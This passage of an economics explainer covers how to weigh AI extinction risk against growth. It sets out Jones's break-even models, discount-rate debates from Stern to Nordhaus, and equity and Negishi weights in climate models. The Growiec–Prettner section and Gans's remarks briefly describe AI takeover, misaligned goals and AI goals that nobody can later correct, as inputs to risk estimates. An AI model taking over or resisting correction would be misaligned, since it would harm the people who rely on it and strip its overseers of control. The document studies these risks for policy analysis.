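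Each year counts for 2 percent less than the year before, 1 point because people discount the future and 1 point because 1 percent of people die each year. On that basis, a lifetime is worth 325 units without AI and 341.7 with 10 percent growth. The gamble breaks even when the chance of surviving, multiplied by 341.7, equals 325, which happens at a risk of 4.9 percent. At η = 1, each doubling of consumption adds as much utility as the last, so utility has no ceiling and a very large gain can justify a very large risk.

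Longer lives avoid the ceiling because they add years instead of improving each one. If AI halves the death rate to 0.5 percent a year, life expectancy doubles to 200 years and the lifetime total rises to 458. The break-even risk is then 29 percent.

The answer is also sensitive to how quickly risk accumulates. In a simpler version of the model, society chooses how long to run AI, which brings 10 percent growth and a 1 percent risk of extinction each year. At η = 1, it should run AI for 40 years, after which consumption has grown 55-fold and the cumulative risk is 33 percent. If the yearly risk is 2 percent, it should not start. At the outset, a year of life is worth six years of consumption, so a 2 percent risk is equivalent to losing 12 percent of a year's consumption, which is more than the 10 percent gain.

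Both versions treat a 10 percent chance of extinction as equivalent to the certain death of 10 percent of the population. Jones acknowledges that many people consider the extinction risk worse, and accounting for that view would lower every figure in the table.

### Why some models favour delay and others speed

Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, drop the assumption that the risk comes only once. In their model, AI can start with the right goals and drift from them later, or economic growth can raise the danger year by year. They also assume that explosive growth requires humans to hand the main decisions to AI, because human decision-making would otherwise slow the economy. Without that handover, consumption grows at 1.75 percent a year.

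They break the probability of catastrophe, meaning extinction or permanent disempowerment, into the probabilities of four events: AI arrives that can do all valuable work, it takes over, its goals are wrong, or its goals are right at first but nobody can correct them later. If each has a probability of 50 percent, the chance of catastrophe is 19 percent and the chance of safe, explosive growth is only 6 percent. If instead arrival is certain, takeover has a probability of 80 percent, and the two kinds of failure have a probability of 10 percent each, the chance of catastrophe is similar, at 15 percent, but the chance of safe, explosive growth is 65 percent. An analyst weighing growth against risk therefore needs to know more than the probability of catastrophe.

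Growiec and Prettner try values of η from 0.7 to 2. They find that when η is above 1 and no policy can remove the risk entirely, society may be better off without the technology. This reverses only if utility has no upper limit, and even then people would pay a great deal for safety.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner conclude, more surprisingly, that faster growth can reduce the total risk of catastrophe. They suggest that humanity may be in a "time of perils", advanced enough to face serious danger but not yet rich enough to spend much on avoiding it. As people get richer, an extra dollar of consumption matters less to them and survival matters more, so they spend more on safety. Suppose the risk is 1 percent a year until incomes double, and safety spending then removes it. At 2 percent growth, incomes double in 35 years and the total risk is 30 percent. At 4 percent growth, they double in 18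 years and the total risk is 16 percent.

This argument for speed works only if the danger depends on how long people spend in the perilous stage. If each new invention brings its own risk, however quickly it arrives, faster growth only brings the same risks sooner. If haste causes mistakes, faster growth increases the danger. The argument also concerns growth in general, whereas speeding up AI in particular could bring the danger forward by more than it brings forward the wealth to deal with it.

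Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman argue in a 2024 paper, as Jones summarises it, that the best policy can be to adopt a powerful technology late if some of its harm is irreversible. Society learns about the danger over time, and it can adopt the technology later but cannot undo a disaster. Waiting for information is less valuable if the only way to learn is to use the technology.

By contrast, Nick Bostrom's 2026 paper on the timing of superintelligence finds that people alive now would often gain by accepting a substantial risk, because they will die of something unless medicine improves greatly. The same reasoning applies in Jones's case of halved death rates. So people who favour speed and people who favour delay mostly disagree about whether waiting makes AI safer and how many people would die of other causes in the meantime.

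### More than one catastrophe

All these calculations consider AI alone. Ian Martin and Robert Pindyck showed in *Averting Catastrophes* (2015) that considering one risk alone can give the wrong answer when society faces several large risks, even if they are unrelated.

Suppose η = 2 and there are two independent dangers, a pandemic and a climate disaster, either of which would permanently lower consumption. Suppose also that removing either one alone would be as good as permanently raising everyone's consumption by 25 percent. People would give up to 20 percent of their consumption to remove that danger, since 1.25 × 0.80 = 1. Removing each danger costs 18 percent of consumption, so each project passes a cost-benefit test.

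In Martin and Pindyck's framework, with η = 2, these benefits add together but the costs multiply:

- Removing one danger gives 1.25 × 0.82 = 1.025, a gain of 2.5 percent.
- Removing both gives 1.50 × 0.82 × 0.82 = 1.009, a gain of 0.9 percent.

Society should therefore do only one of the two projects, although each looks worthwhile by itself. Once the first danger has gone, people can expect a better future, and protecting them from the second is worth less. The second project raises the total from 1.25 to 1.50, a gain of 20 percent, but it would need a gain of 22 percent to justify its cost.

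Extinction adds an effect in the opposite direction, because protection against a pandemic in 2050 is useful only if people are still alive then. If the risk of extinction from AI before 2050 is 10 percent, removing it makes the pandemic measure 11 percent more valuable, because 1/0.9 is 1.11. The same applies to cutting carbon emissions, whose benefits come even later.

Budget limits have the opposite effect. If a country spent 15.8 percent of GDP on AI safety, its people would have 84.2 percent of their consumption left, and at η = 2 each remaining dollar would matter 1.41 times as much. A pandemic programme whose benefits were 1.3 times its costs would pass a cost-benefit test before the AI spending and fail it afterwards. These interactions are small enough to ignore for programmes that cost a fraction of 1 percent of GDP, but they matter if a country spends as much on AI safety as the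 larger estimates.

### Can money buy safety?

Jones's result depends on how effective safety spending is, which nobody has measured. Lashkari, who discussed the paper at a conference, contrasts AI with Covid, where the deaths and the costs of preventing them were both fairly clear. With AI, it is unclear even what the money would buy. Lashkari still praises the attempt, arguing that economists should not abandon important problems for lack of data. Jones handles the uncertainty with simulations that vary effectiveness across almost its whole possible range. This is reasonable, but the average result then depends on the range Jones chose.

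A related objection is that safety research could not use that much money. Shulman and Thornley allow up to $10 billion over a decade for AI safety and governance, while 15.8 percent of American GDP is about $4.9 trillion a year. Lashkari puts US spending on climate at 0.6 to 1.2 percent of GDP. The best answer is that "spending" can include lost output as well as research budgets. The 4 percent of GDP that Jones says Americans gave up during Covid was mostly lost output from people staying at home, and slowing AI down would be a cost of the same kind.

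But that answer changes the model. Jones takes income as given, so safety spending never slows growth. If safety means slower AI, society also gives up some of the growth and medical progress that drive the results in *The A.I. Dilemma*. Lashkari similarly notes that most proposals for reducing the risk also affect how fast AI develops. The amount of safety and the pace of AI then have to be chosen together.

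In *i think we will be ok*, the economist Joshua Gans thinks that slowing AI dramatically is the only known way to reduce the risk from superintelligence, but he predicts that governments and companies won't do it because AI is too valuable. His prediction leaves open whether they would be right not to. He also doubts the danger, arguing that superintelligence would have a motive to kill people only if they threatened it, and that people would not threaten something so valuable to them. Growiec and Prettner describe a different motive, competition for energy and raw materials, which would not depend on a threat.

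Jones's typical person is also an average American. In the 2023 paper, at η = 2, the average person values a year of life at 6 years of consumption, but someone who consumes half as much values it at only 2.5 years of their own consumption. The poorer person would pay a much smaller share of income for safety and would accept more risk in return for growth. Chevalier notes that European estimates of the VSL are about half the American ones. Using one average person hides these differences, and most of the world is poorer than Americans or Europeans.

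Climate models have a comparable weakness in their damage functions, which Pindyck has called arbitrary. But climate economists have evidence about the cost of prevention. They can look up the price of a wind farm and work out how many tonnes of carbon dioxide it avoids, so a government can find the cheapest way to meet an emissions target. An AI regulator that set a ceiling on the chance of catastrophe could not yet do the same, because no test shows how much a safety measure lowers that chance.

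## Choose a discount rate

A country pays for AI safety now, and most of the benefit comes later. To compare the two, an analyst needs a discount rate, r, which converts future dollars into today's. Climate economists have argued about this rate for more than thirty years, because the choice can change today's value of preventing the same damage a century from now by a factor of fifty.

### The Ramsey rule

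Frank Ramsey worked out the standard formula for the discount rate in 1928. It combines two reasons for valuing a future dollar less than a dollar today.

There are two reasons to discount future benefits. The first is that people will probably be richer, so an extra dollar will do them less good. If consumption per head grows by 2 percent a year, and each 1 percent of growth reduces the good an extra dollar does by about 2 percent (η = 2), that good falls by about 4 percent a year. The second is pure time preference, ρ, which makes welfare count for less only because it comes later. If ρ is 1 percent, the discount rate is about 5 percent, and a dollar next year is worth about 95 cents today.

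Over t years, growth multiplies consumption by e^(gt), so marginal utility falls to e^(−ηgt) of its present level. Time preference multiplies that by e^(−ρt). The exponents add up, which gives the Ramsey rule:

r = ρ + ηg

The Stern Review and Nordhaus put different numbers into it.

| | ρ | η | g | r | $1 in 10 years is worth | $1 in 100 years is worth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stern | 0.1% | 1 | 1.3% | 1.4% | 87 cents | 25 cents |
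| Nordhaus | 1.5% | 2 | about 2% | 5.5% | 59 cents | 0.5 cents |

Most of the public argument was about ρ, but ρ accounts for only 1.4 points of the 4.1-point gap, and the growth term accounts for the rest. *Sacrifice, discounting and climate policy* (Karp 2009) reports Nordhaus's DICE results under each set of assumptions. At a discount rate of about 5.5 percent, the best carbon tax was about $35 per ton of carbon, with emissions cut by 14 percent. With Stern's values of ρ and η, the tax was $350 and the cut was 53 percent.

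*A Review of The Stern Review on the Economics of Climate Change* (Weitzman 2007) shows the same thing without a climate model. If the world can spend 1 percent of GDP now to prevent damage worth 5 percent of GDP in a century, the benefits are 4.5 times the costs with Stern's inputs. They are about a tenth of the costs with growth of 2 percent and a discount rate of 6 percent, values Weitzman thought closer to what most economists would choose. Growth hardly affects Stern's result, because a richer world loses more dollars but, at η = 1, each dollar matters proportionally less.

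### Ethics or interest rates

Stern chose ρ on ethical grounds. He argued that a person's suffering is equally bad in 2030 or in 2130, so the date alone should not reduce its weight. Ramsey had held the same view.

In *A Review of the Stern Review on the Economics of Climate Change*, Nordhaus (2007) objected that the case for drastic immediate emissions cuts depends decisively on combining a near-zero ρ with a specific utility formula. Nordhaus and Weitzman both wanted to infer the rate from how people save and invest. Weitzman argued that economists should not mistake their own preferences for other people's, and complained of "philosopher-king ethical judgements".

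Another argument for using market returns is practical. A dollar invested at 5.5 percent a year grows to about $210 in a century. If a dollar spent on cutting emissions would save future people only $50 of damage, they would be better off with the investment. But the argument holds only if somebody makes the investment and leaves it alone for a hundred years. If the present generation spends the dollar instead, the comparison has no bearing on what future people get.

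Dasgupta (2006), in *Accounting for well-being*, accepted Stern's ρ and attacked his η. Dasgupta asked how much a society with those values should save. In a simple economy where all growth comes from saving, the best share of income to save is

s = (r − ρ) / (ηr)

With a 4 percent return on investment and the Stern Review's values of ρ = 0.1 percent and η = 1, the best saving rate is 97.5 percent. Britain was saving about 15 percent, and Dasgupta called the result "patently absurd". This counts less against the Review's values than it seems to, because the alternatives also fail to match what people do. Doubling η to 2 still gives 49 percent, and Weitzman's preferred values give 33 percent. The calculation also leaves out technical progress, which makes later generations richer even if nobody saves more and so lowers the best saving rate. But Dasgupta was right that the Review should have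 shown how its results changed with η. A higher η makes climate policy less urgent if people in the future are sure to be rich, and more urgent if there is a serious chance that they will be poor.

The philosopher John Broome thinks the critics were making an ethical choice too. They accused Stern of arrogantly imposing his own values. Broome replies in *Philosophy protects the climate* (2025) that their own ethical theory, which takes the rate from financial markets, is not a good one. One weakness is that people who are not yet born do not lend or borrow, so market rates show only how living people trade off their own present and future, and perhaps their children's.

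It is also unclear which market rate to use. Weitzman put the average return after inflation at about 1 percent a year on short-term US government debt and 7 percent on shares. The usual theory, with ρ, g and the yearly variation in growth at 2 percent and η at 2, predicts 5.9 percent for government debt and 6 percent for shares. The relevant rate depends on how closely a project's payoff follows the economy. A project that pays off mainly when the economy does well should be discounted at 7 percent, and one whose payoff is unrelated to the economy at 1 percent. Weitzman showed that the rate for a project halfway between is 1.7 percent over a century, close to Stern's figure.

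A measure that prevents an AI disaster resembles insurance, because its benefits come when things would otherwise have gone badly. This points to a low rate. However, Jones notes that the futures with the fastest AI growth are also probably the most dangerous, so the benefits may come when the survivors are rich, which would point to a higher rate. Christian Gollier, Frederick van der Ploeg and Jiakun Zheng later surveyed economists on discounting. According to a summary by the Aix-Marseille School of Economics (AMSE, 2024), rates that suit each project are important in theory, but there is a reluctance to change rates in practice.

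### What economists and philosophers recommend

*Discounting disentangled* (Drupp, Freeman and colleagues, 2018) surveyed economists who had published on discounting, and 185 gave numbers. The median recommendation for projects lasting more than a century was 2 percent. Answers ranged from 0 to 10 percent, but 92 percent of respondents were comfortable with some rate between 1 and 3 percent. The most common value of ρ was zero and the median was 0.5 percent. On average, respondents thought the rate should be based about 62 percent on ethics and 38 percent on market returns. Economists who relied only on markets would recommend a rate about 2 percentage points higher than those who relied only on ethics.

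Most respondents did not apply the Ramsey rule to their own inputs, which implied an average rate of 3.5 percent, but the average recommendation was 2.3 percent. Many pointed to uncertainty about the future, which makes a guaranteed future dollar more valuable, as in Weitzman's model of catastrophe. At ρ = 1 percent, η = 2 and growth of 2 percent, r is 5 percent. Under the paper's formula for sudden losses, adding a 1 percent chance each year of losing half of all consumption lowers r to 1.9 percent.

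The same team then put its questions to philosophers. *Philosophers and Economists Can Agree on the Intergenerational Discount Rate*, by Nesje, Drupp and colleagues, reports 29 replies, only 15 of which included any numbers. The philosophers' average discount rate was also 2.3 percent, and all but one would accept 2 percent, though their median ρ was zero.

So 2 percent is a sensible default for climate policy. It is less useful for AI, because the economists who recommended it forecast growth of only 1.7 percent a year. Their recommendation doesn't apply if AI makes growth several times faster.

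### Ten years instead of a hundred

Many people who worry about AI expect the danger within a decade or two. A dollar lost ten years from now is worth 87 cents today at Stern's rate and 59 cents at Nordhaus's, a ratio of about 1.5. Estimates of the probability of catastrophe differ by a factor of 35, so an agency considering losses in the 2030s should spend little of its time on the discount rate.

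The danger being uncertain helps too. Karp compares a loss that is certain to start in 200 years with a loss that has a 0.5 percent chance of starting each year, so that it arrives after 200 years on average. Raising ρ from 1 to 3 percent cuts what people would pay to avoid the certain loss by a factor of 55. For the uncertain loss, the share of welfare worth giving up to remove the hazard is

h / (h + ρ)

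where h is the yearly chance. It falls from 33 to 14 percent, a factor of only 2.3, because some of the danger comes soon. At h = 0.5 percent, the share is 83 percent with Stern's ρ and 25 percent with Nordhaus's.

The discount rate still matters for a large catastrophe if it is far away. Nordhaus suggested in 2009 that discounting is a second-order issue when the outlook is catastrophic, and Karp disagreed. In Karp's example, people can set aside consumption for a century from now, when there is a small chance that the world will otherwise have nothing. With η = 2 and a 5 percent chance of that outcome, the best amount to set aside is 21 percent of consumption using Stern's ρ and 10 percent using Nordhaus's. Doubling the chance to 10 percent raises Nordhaus's figure only to 14 percent. The discount rate therefore matters about as much as the probability when the catastrophe is a century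 away.

The dispute over ρ matters for extinction even if it happens soon, because extinction also removes the value of every later year. If each future year is as good as this one, the whole future is worth 1/ρ years of present welfare, which is 1,000 years with Stern's ρ and 67 with Nordhaus's. If the analyst counts only people alive today and gives each of them another 40 years, the totals are 39 and 30. Most of the disagreement about ρ is therefore about how much weight to give people who have not been born.

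An analyst who is unsure about ρ should average the totals that the possible rates produce, not the rates themselves. If Stern and Nordhaus are equally likely to be right, the future is worth 533 years, whereas using their average rate of 0.8 percent would give only 125. Very low rates can dominate this average, since a 1 percent chance that ρ is 0.001 percent adds 1,000 years by itself. Weitzman (2011) reached a similar conclusion about climate in *Additive Damages, Fat-Tailed Climate Dynamics, and Uncertain Discounting*. If money cannot replace what is lost, and the tail of possible temperatures is fat, then even a tiny probability that ρ is near zero makes the expected loss grow without limit.

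In Jones's simplest model of growth against extinction, ρ does not affect how much risk to take. Society gets the growth for ever if it survives and loses everything for ever if it does not, and discounting shrinks both in the same proportion. ρ does affect how much to spend on safety, because the spending comes before the benefits.

### If AI makes people much richer

If consumption grows 10 percent a year, with η at 2 and ρ at 1 percent, the discount rate is 21 percent. A dollar in ten years is then worth about 13 cents today, because consumption will have grown 2.6-fold and each extra dollar will matter much less. This is the right way to treat money. A storm that destroys $1 billion of property in 2036 would matter far less to people that rich than the same loss would today, provided the growth reaches the people who lose the property.

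Discounting deaths in the same way would be a serious mistake, because the value of a year of life rises with income, and at η = 2 it rises faster than income. After ten years of 10 percent growth, Jones's figure of $250,000 for a year of an average American's life becomes about $1.85 million. Discounting that at 13 cents on the dollar gives $250,000, the same as today. An analyst who kept the value at $250,000 and still discounted it at 21 percent would get about $34,000.

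The growth term cancels because converting the welfare from a year of life into future dollars divides it by marginal utility, and the growth part of the discount rate multiplies it by marginal utility again. This leaves the welfare itself, discounted only at ρ. Agencies that value lives saved in the future therefore have to raise the VSL in line with the growth they assume when they discount.

Some climate damage works the same way. Weitzman gives an example with 4°C of warming in 150 years, 2 percent growth, an η of 2 and a ρ of zero. People today would give up 0.4 percent of consumption to prevent the damage if it lowers output, but 7.5 percent if it harms things that money cannot easily replace, such as health or biodiversity. Thomas Sterner and Martin Persson put a utility formula of this kind into DICE and found that much stricter emissions cuts were best. Extinction is an extreme example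 of a loss that money cannot replace.

In a later reply to his critics, *Ethics, Equity and the Economics of Climate Change Paper 2*, Stern (2014) says that many errors in discounting come from paying too little attention to how large the damage could be. The Ramsey rule takes growth as given, which is reasonable for a small project. But a catastrophe changes growth, so a rate based on a prosperous future doesn't apply to a ruined one. An analysis of AI risk therefore has to compute a separate rate for each future it considers.

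### Extinction as a reason to discount

Stern set ρ at 0.1 percent rather than zero because humanity might not survive to receive the benefits. That figure is a yearly chance of extinction, which adds up to about 10 percent over a century. Nesje and colleagues report that extinction risk was the most common reason the surveyed economists and philosophers gave for a positive ρ. The British Treasury's discount rate also includes a term for the risk of catastrophe, L. Oxera's *A formula for success* (2020) gives the Treasury's rule as r = δ + L + μg, where μ is the same as η. The total was 3.5 percent, falling after 30 years.

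A 5 percent chance that AI kills everyone within a decade is a hazard of about 0.5 percent a year, five times Stern's figure. Adding it to his ρ raises his discount rate from 1.4 to 1.9 percent for that decade. If the danger then ends, all later benefits are worth 5 percent less, but if it continues at the same rate for a century, benefits at the end of the century are worth about 40 percent less. Someone who expects the danger from AI to be brief therefore has little reason to ignore climate damage in 2126.

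This adjustment applies only to extinction. If people permanently lose control to AI systems but survive, their welfare still counts, and it may be much lower than today's.

Including the AI hazard in the discount rate is right for a dam or a flood barrier, which is useful only if people are alive. But a policy meant to reduce that hazard changes the discount rate, so using a fixed rate would misstate its value. Suppose each future year is as good as this one, other reasons for discounting come to 1 percent a year, the AI hazard is 0.5 percent a year, and a safety policy would permanently halve that hazard. Without the policy, the future is worth 1/0.015, or about 67 years of present welfare. With it, the future is worth 1/0.0125, or 80 years, so the policy is worth about 13 years.

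Now suppose the analyst includes the hazard in a standard rate of 1.5 percent and uses that rate both with and without the policy. The future is worth 67 years either way, so the policy appears to do nothing. If the analyst keeps the 1.5 percent rate but also calculates the chance of survival separately for each case, the hazard is counted twice. The totals are then 57 years with the policy and 50 without it, and the benefit falls from 13 years to 7. To avoid both mistakes, the analyst should leave the AI hazard out of the discount rate and put it into the survival probabilities. Risks that the policy does not affect, such as nuclear war, can stay in the rate.

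Market interest rates are hard to use as a discount rate for AI risk because a high rate could reflect either of two opposite beliefs. Savers who expected AI to make them rich would have less reason to save, and so would savers who expected it to kill them. Both expectations would raise interest rates. An analyst who used the market rate would therefore give less weight to the benefits of safety the more investors feared extinction. Low rates would be some evidence that investors expect neither outcome, although they could also mean that investors have not thought much about AI.

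### When nobody knows the rate

In his 2007 review, Weitzman also considered what to do if nobody can say whether Stern or his critics are right. Suppose r is equally likely to be 1.4 or 6 percent. The analyst should average the present values at the two rates, rather than use the average rate of 3.7 percent. A dollar in a century is worth 25 cents today at 1.4 percent and a quarter of a cent at 6 percent, which averages to about 12 cents. A single rate of about 2 percent gives the same value. Over long periods, the present value at the higher rate adds almost nothing to the average, so the equivalent single rate falls towards the lower one.

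The same arithmetic applies when the chance of extinction is uncertain. Suppose the yearly chance is equally likely to be zero or 2 percent. The chance of surviving a century is then 57 percent, compared with 37 percent if the yearly chance is known to be 1 percent.

| Years ahead | Equivalent discount rate, if r is 1.4% or 6% | Equivalent hazard, if it is 0% or 2% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.7% | 1.00% |
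| 10 | 3.4% | 0.95% |
| 50 | 2.6% | 0.76% |
| 100 | 2.1% | 0.57% |
| 300 | 1.6% | 0.23% |

The same averaging applies when AI makes future growth uncertain. If growth is equally likely to be 2 or 10 percent, with η = 2 and ρ = 1 percent, the discount rate is 5 or 21 percent. Averaging the two discount factors gives an equivalent rate of about 10 percent over ten years and 6.4 percent over fifty, so the chance of explosive growth has less effect on the rate over longer horizons.

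Dong, Tol and Wang (2025), in *The Weitzman premium on the social cost of carbon*, apply Weitzman's averaging to people who disagree. They used survey answers from 79,273 people in 76 countries to estimate each person's ρ and η. Using the average preferences gives a social cost of carbon of $5.40 per tonne of carbon. Calculating the cost for each person and then averaging gives $30.50, almost six times as much. The second figure is higher because a patient minority's preferences imply a very high cost, while impatient people's preferences imply a cost near zero, which cannot fall much further to offset it.

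The survey asked about private choices over short periods, and Dong and colleagues rescaled the answers to fit the range given by the economists Drupp surveyed. That makes the sixfold ratio more credible than either dollar figure. The averaging is also harder to justify for tastes than for facts. If there is one correct rate and nobody knows it, the average of the present values is an expected value. But if people differ in how much they value the future, the same method gives the patient minority most of the influence over the distant future, and about 77 percent of the respondents would have chosen a lower price than the average. Whether that is fair to the majority is a political question, though future generations might reasonably think their interests deserved the extra weight.

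For AI policy, uncertainty about the hazard does not always favour more spending. If the annual hazard is equally likely to be zero or 2 percent, and other discounting is 1 percent a year, the future is worth 100 years of present welfare in the first case and 33 in the second, or 67 on average. With a certain hazard of 1 percent, it is worth 50. Removing the hazard raises the value to 100, so removal is worth 33 years on average when the hazard is unknown and 50 when it is certainly 1 percent. Uncertainty raises the expected value of the future, but it also means there is an even chance that the hazard is zero and the spending achieves nothing.

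## Weight gains and losses by income

Equity weights apply the reasoning behind the growth term in the Ramsey rule to people alive at the same time. A dollar lost by someone poorer than a chosen reference person counts as more than a dollar, and one lost by someone richer counts as less.

The weight is the affected person's marginal utility, c^(−η), divided by the reference person's:

weight = (reference income / affected person's income)^η

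Agencies usually use income in place of consumption because they have better income data. Suppose the reference person earns $50,000 a year and someone who earns $7,000 a year loses $100 in a flood. The ratio of their incomes is about 7.1. The weighted loss is about $710 at η = 1, $1,570 at η = 1.4, and $5,100 at η = 2.

| Income of the affected person | Weight at η = 1 | Weight at η = 1.4 | Weight at η = 2 |
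|---|---|---|---|
| $7,000 | 7.1 | 15.7 | 51 |
| $25,000 | 2 | 2.6 | 4 |
| $50,000 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| $100,000 | 0.5 | 0.38 | 0.25 |

### Whose income to use as the reference

Suppose a regulation costs people earning $50,000 a total of $100 million. It prevents total losses of $10 million among people earning $7,000 and $20 million among people earning $50,000. In plain dollars, the benefits are $30 million, so the regulation fails a cost-benefit test. At η = 1.4, with the richer group as the reference, the benefits are $157 million plus $20 million, or $177 million, and it passes.

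If the poorer group is the reference, a dollar to someone on $50,000 has a weight of 0.064. The benefits fall to $11.3 million and the costs to $6.4 million. Every figure is about 16 times smaller, but the benefits are still 1.77 times the costs. The choice of reference income therefore can't change which projects pass or how they rank. Prest, Rennels and colleagues (2024, *Science*) compare it to a choice of units.

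The units do matter when someone mixes them. An official who compared the weighted benefits of $11.3 million with the unweighted cost of $100 million would wrongly reject the regulation. Agencies can easily make this mistake with the social cost of carbon, because they take that figure from one study and the costs of the policy from another. Anthoff, Hepburn and Tol (2007), in *Equity Weighting and the Marginal Damage Costs of Climate Change*, valued the same tonne of carbon dioxide at about 93 cents with sub-Saharan African incomes as the reference, $14 with the world average, $73 with American incomes and $97 with Japanese ones. They recommend using the income of the people who will pay for the policy as the reference, since those people's costs then need no adjustment.

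Equity weights also overlap with discounting. If the income of the person on $7,000 grows by 2 percent a year, it will reach about $18,800 in fifty years, and the weight at η = 1.4 will fall from 15.7 to 3.9. That fall already accounts for the growth part of the discount rate, so an analyst who uses the weight of 3.9 should discount only for pure time preference. Using the full Ramsey rate would count the growth twice. Anthoff and colleagues found that one of Tol's own earlier papers had combined the two steps wrongly, which changed the result by a factor of two.

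### The price of a life in 1995

Equity weights came into climate economics through a dispute over a chapter on climate damage that David Pearce, of University College London, and other economists wrote for the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. They valued a death in the richest countries at $1.5 million and a death in poorer developing countries at $100,000, according to the journalist Fred Pearce (1995), in *Global row over value of human life*. The figures reflected what people in each place were willing and able to pay to avoid a risk of death.

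India's environment minister, Kamal Nath, wrote to ministers around the world calling the calculations "absurd and discriminatory". At a meeting in Geneva that July, delegates from India, China, Brazil, Cuba and other countries vetoed a summary of the chapter. They wanted a single value for everyone, preferably the higher one.

The choice could affect climate policy as well as dignity. Aubrey Meyer of the Global Commons Institute, a London pressure group, said the chapter put the damage from doubled carbon dioxide at 1.5 to 2 percent of world output, while preventing the doubling would cost more than 2 percent. Governments could conclude that doing nothing was cheaper. Meyer told The Independent that the low values seemed to "endorse the economics of genocide". David Pearce denied that the chapter argued for inaction and called the dispute one of "scientific correctness versus political correctness".

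David Pearce also said that averaging the values would hardly change the chapter's overall conclusions. Yet Times Higher Education reported that, according to the rewritten summary, the authors would have reached the opposite conclusion if they had valued all lives equally. Both claims could be true, because valuing lives equally can mean using either the average value or the rich-country value for every death. Suppose four fifths of people live where the value is $100,000 and one fifth where it is $1.5 million, so the average is $380,000. If climate change kills the same share of people everywhere, using the average for every death doesn't change the total, while using $1.5 million makes it about four times as large. If all the deaths happen in the poorer countries, even the average value makes the total 3.8 times as large.

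Pearce defended the method by arguing that people on different incomes value risks differently, and that treating everyone alike would end with "allocating all our national income to life-saving". He had a point about spending within a poor country. If its government taxed people on $7,000 a year to fund road safety at the American VSL, they would have to give up things they needed more. But in climate policy, people in rich countries would pay for much of the protection. In that case, a poorer person's lower VSL mainly reflects how little money they have, and is weak evidence of how much they value their life.

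Critics found other faults in the chapter. Meyer pointed out that it valued future deaths as if poor countries would stay poor, although the panel's emissions forecasts assumed that they would grow richer. Costanza (1997), reviewing the published volume, complained that its damage estimates ignored possible catastrophes and the distribution of income across space and time. Michael Grubb, an energy specialist at the Royal Institute of International Affairs, told The Independent that the range of 1.5 to 2 percent was "ridiculously definite". He thought the damage could be anything from almost nothing to 25 percent of world output, an uncertainty that valuing lives equally would not have removed.

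### When weighted lives come out equal

Weights offer a way to keep people's own valuations and still count their lives equally. The climate model that Anthoff and colleagues used sets the VSL at 200 times yearly income. That is $10 million for someone on $50,000 and $1.4 million for someone on $7,000. At η = 1 the second person's weight is 7.1, and $1.4 million times 7.1 is $10 million. This works at every income, because the income cancels:

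(200 × income) × (reference income / income) = 200 × reference income

The weights cancel the differences in VSL only if η equals the rate at which VSL rises with income. If VSL is proportional to income but η is 1.4, the poorer person's life counts for $22 million, more than twice the richer person's. At η = 2 it counts for $71 million. An analyst who believes that η is 2 should therefore expect VSL to fall much faster than income from richer to poorer people, as Jones's utility formula implies at η = 2. In that formula, someone who consumes half the average values a year of life at 1.25 times average consumption. Multiplying by the weight of 4 gives 5, compared with 6 for the average person. The poorer person's life still counts for a little less because the formula gives that person less enjoyment from consumption. People who object to even that gap can assign every life the same value.

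The panel's next assessment, in 2001, described the simplest version of this approach. According to its section *The Use of Average Damages*, many analysts considered different values unacceptable in an international policy and used one average VSL for all countries. One estimate of the world average was about 1 million euros. Fankhauser, Tol and Pearce had shown in 1997 that using average values is equivalent to applying income weights at η = 1. David Pearce, whose chapter started the dispute, thus helped propose a solution to it. Their paper also allowed society's aversion to inequality to differ from people's aversion to risk, so an analyst need not use the same η for both.

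Applying income weights to deaths already valued at an average value of a statistical life adjusts for income twice. If every life is valued at $10 million, an income weight of 7.1 raises the value for a person with an income of $7,000 to $71 million. James Mirrlees warned in 1978 that estimated prices for things without a market might already reflect the distribution of income.

In 1996, Azar and Sterner applied weights to all climate damage, not only to deaths. Their *Discounting and distributional considerations in the context of global warming* assumed that a doubling of carbon dioxide would cost rich and poor countries the same 1.5 percent of income. Someone on $50,000 loses $750 and someone on $7,000 loses $105. With η = 1, both losses count as $750. With no pure time preference, they estimated the damage at $260 to $590 per tonne of carbon ($71 to $161 per tonne of carbon dioxide),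 50 to 100 times Nordhaus's figure. The gap comes from the equity weights, a lower discount rate and a more accurate model of how long carbon stays in the air.

### Negishi weights

Economists who build climate models with several regions have often used weights that work in the opposite direction. If a model maximises the sum of everyone's utility, the easiest improvement is to move money from rich regions to poor ones until incomes are equal. In 1996 Nordhaus and Zili Yang considered such transfers politically unrealistic. They also wanted RICE, their regional version of DICE, to produce one carbon price for the whole world, because a single price cuts emissions at the lowest cost in dollars.

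They achieved both with weights based on a theorem by the economist Takashi Negishi. Each person's utility is multiplied by c^η, the inverse of the marginal utility of consumption. An extra dollar then adds

c^η × c^(−η) = 1

wherever it goes, so moving it from a rich region to a poor one brings no gain. The price of this convenience is that the welfare of rich people counts for far more. In RICE, with η at 1.5, an American's welfare gets roughly 70 times the weight of an African's in 2025, according to Lang (2026), in *Optimal Carbon Prices in an Unequal World*. Several other well-known models use Negishi weights too.

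Elizabeth Stanton and others criticised these weights for treating human welfare as more valuable in richer places. The weights are also inconsistent, because the model assumes that a dollar does less good for a rich person in 2100 than for a poorer person today, but does not apply the same assumption to rich and poor people alive today. David Anthoff and others found that when the weights change over time, as they do in RICE, they distort how much each region saves.

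Nordhaus defends the model as a simulation of how competitive markets behave, rather than a guide to what a fair planner would do. If the existing distribution of wealth is unacceptable, he wrote, the maximisation "has no compelling normative properties". This is a reasonable defence of the model, but it does not justify calling the result the optimal carbon price, as people often do. Lang points out that anyone who draws policy advice from the model needs a separate ethical argument for the weights. The same applies to an unweighted cost-benefit analysis, because counting every dollar equally implicitly gives more weight to the welfare of people who have more dollars.

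A better argument for unweighted totals is that cash redistributes more cheaply than projects do. Suppose a scheme costs taxpayers $100 million and gives people with incomes of $7,000 benefits worth $30 million. At η = 1 the weighted benefits are $214 million, so the scheme passes. But if the government instead gave those people the $100 million in cash and lost 20 percent in the transfer, they would get $80 million. Economists who accept this argument would choose the projects with the largest total in dollars and leave fairness to taxes and transfers.

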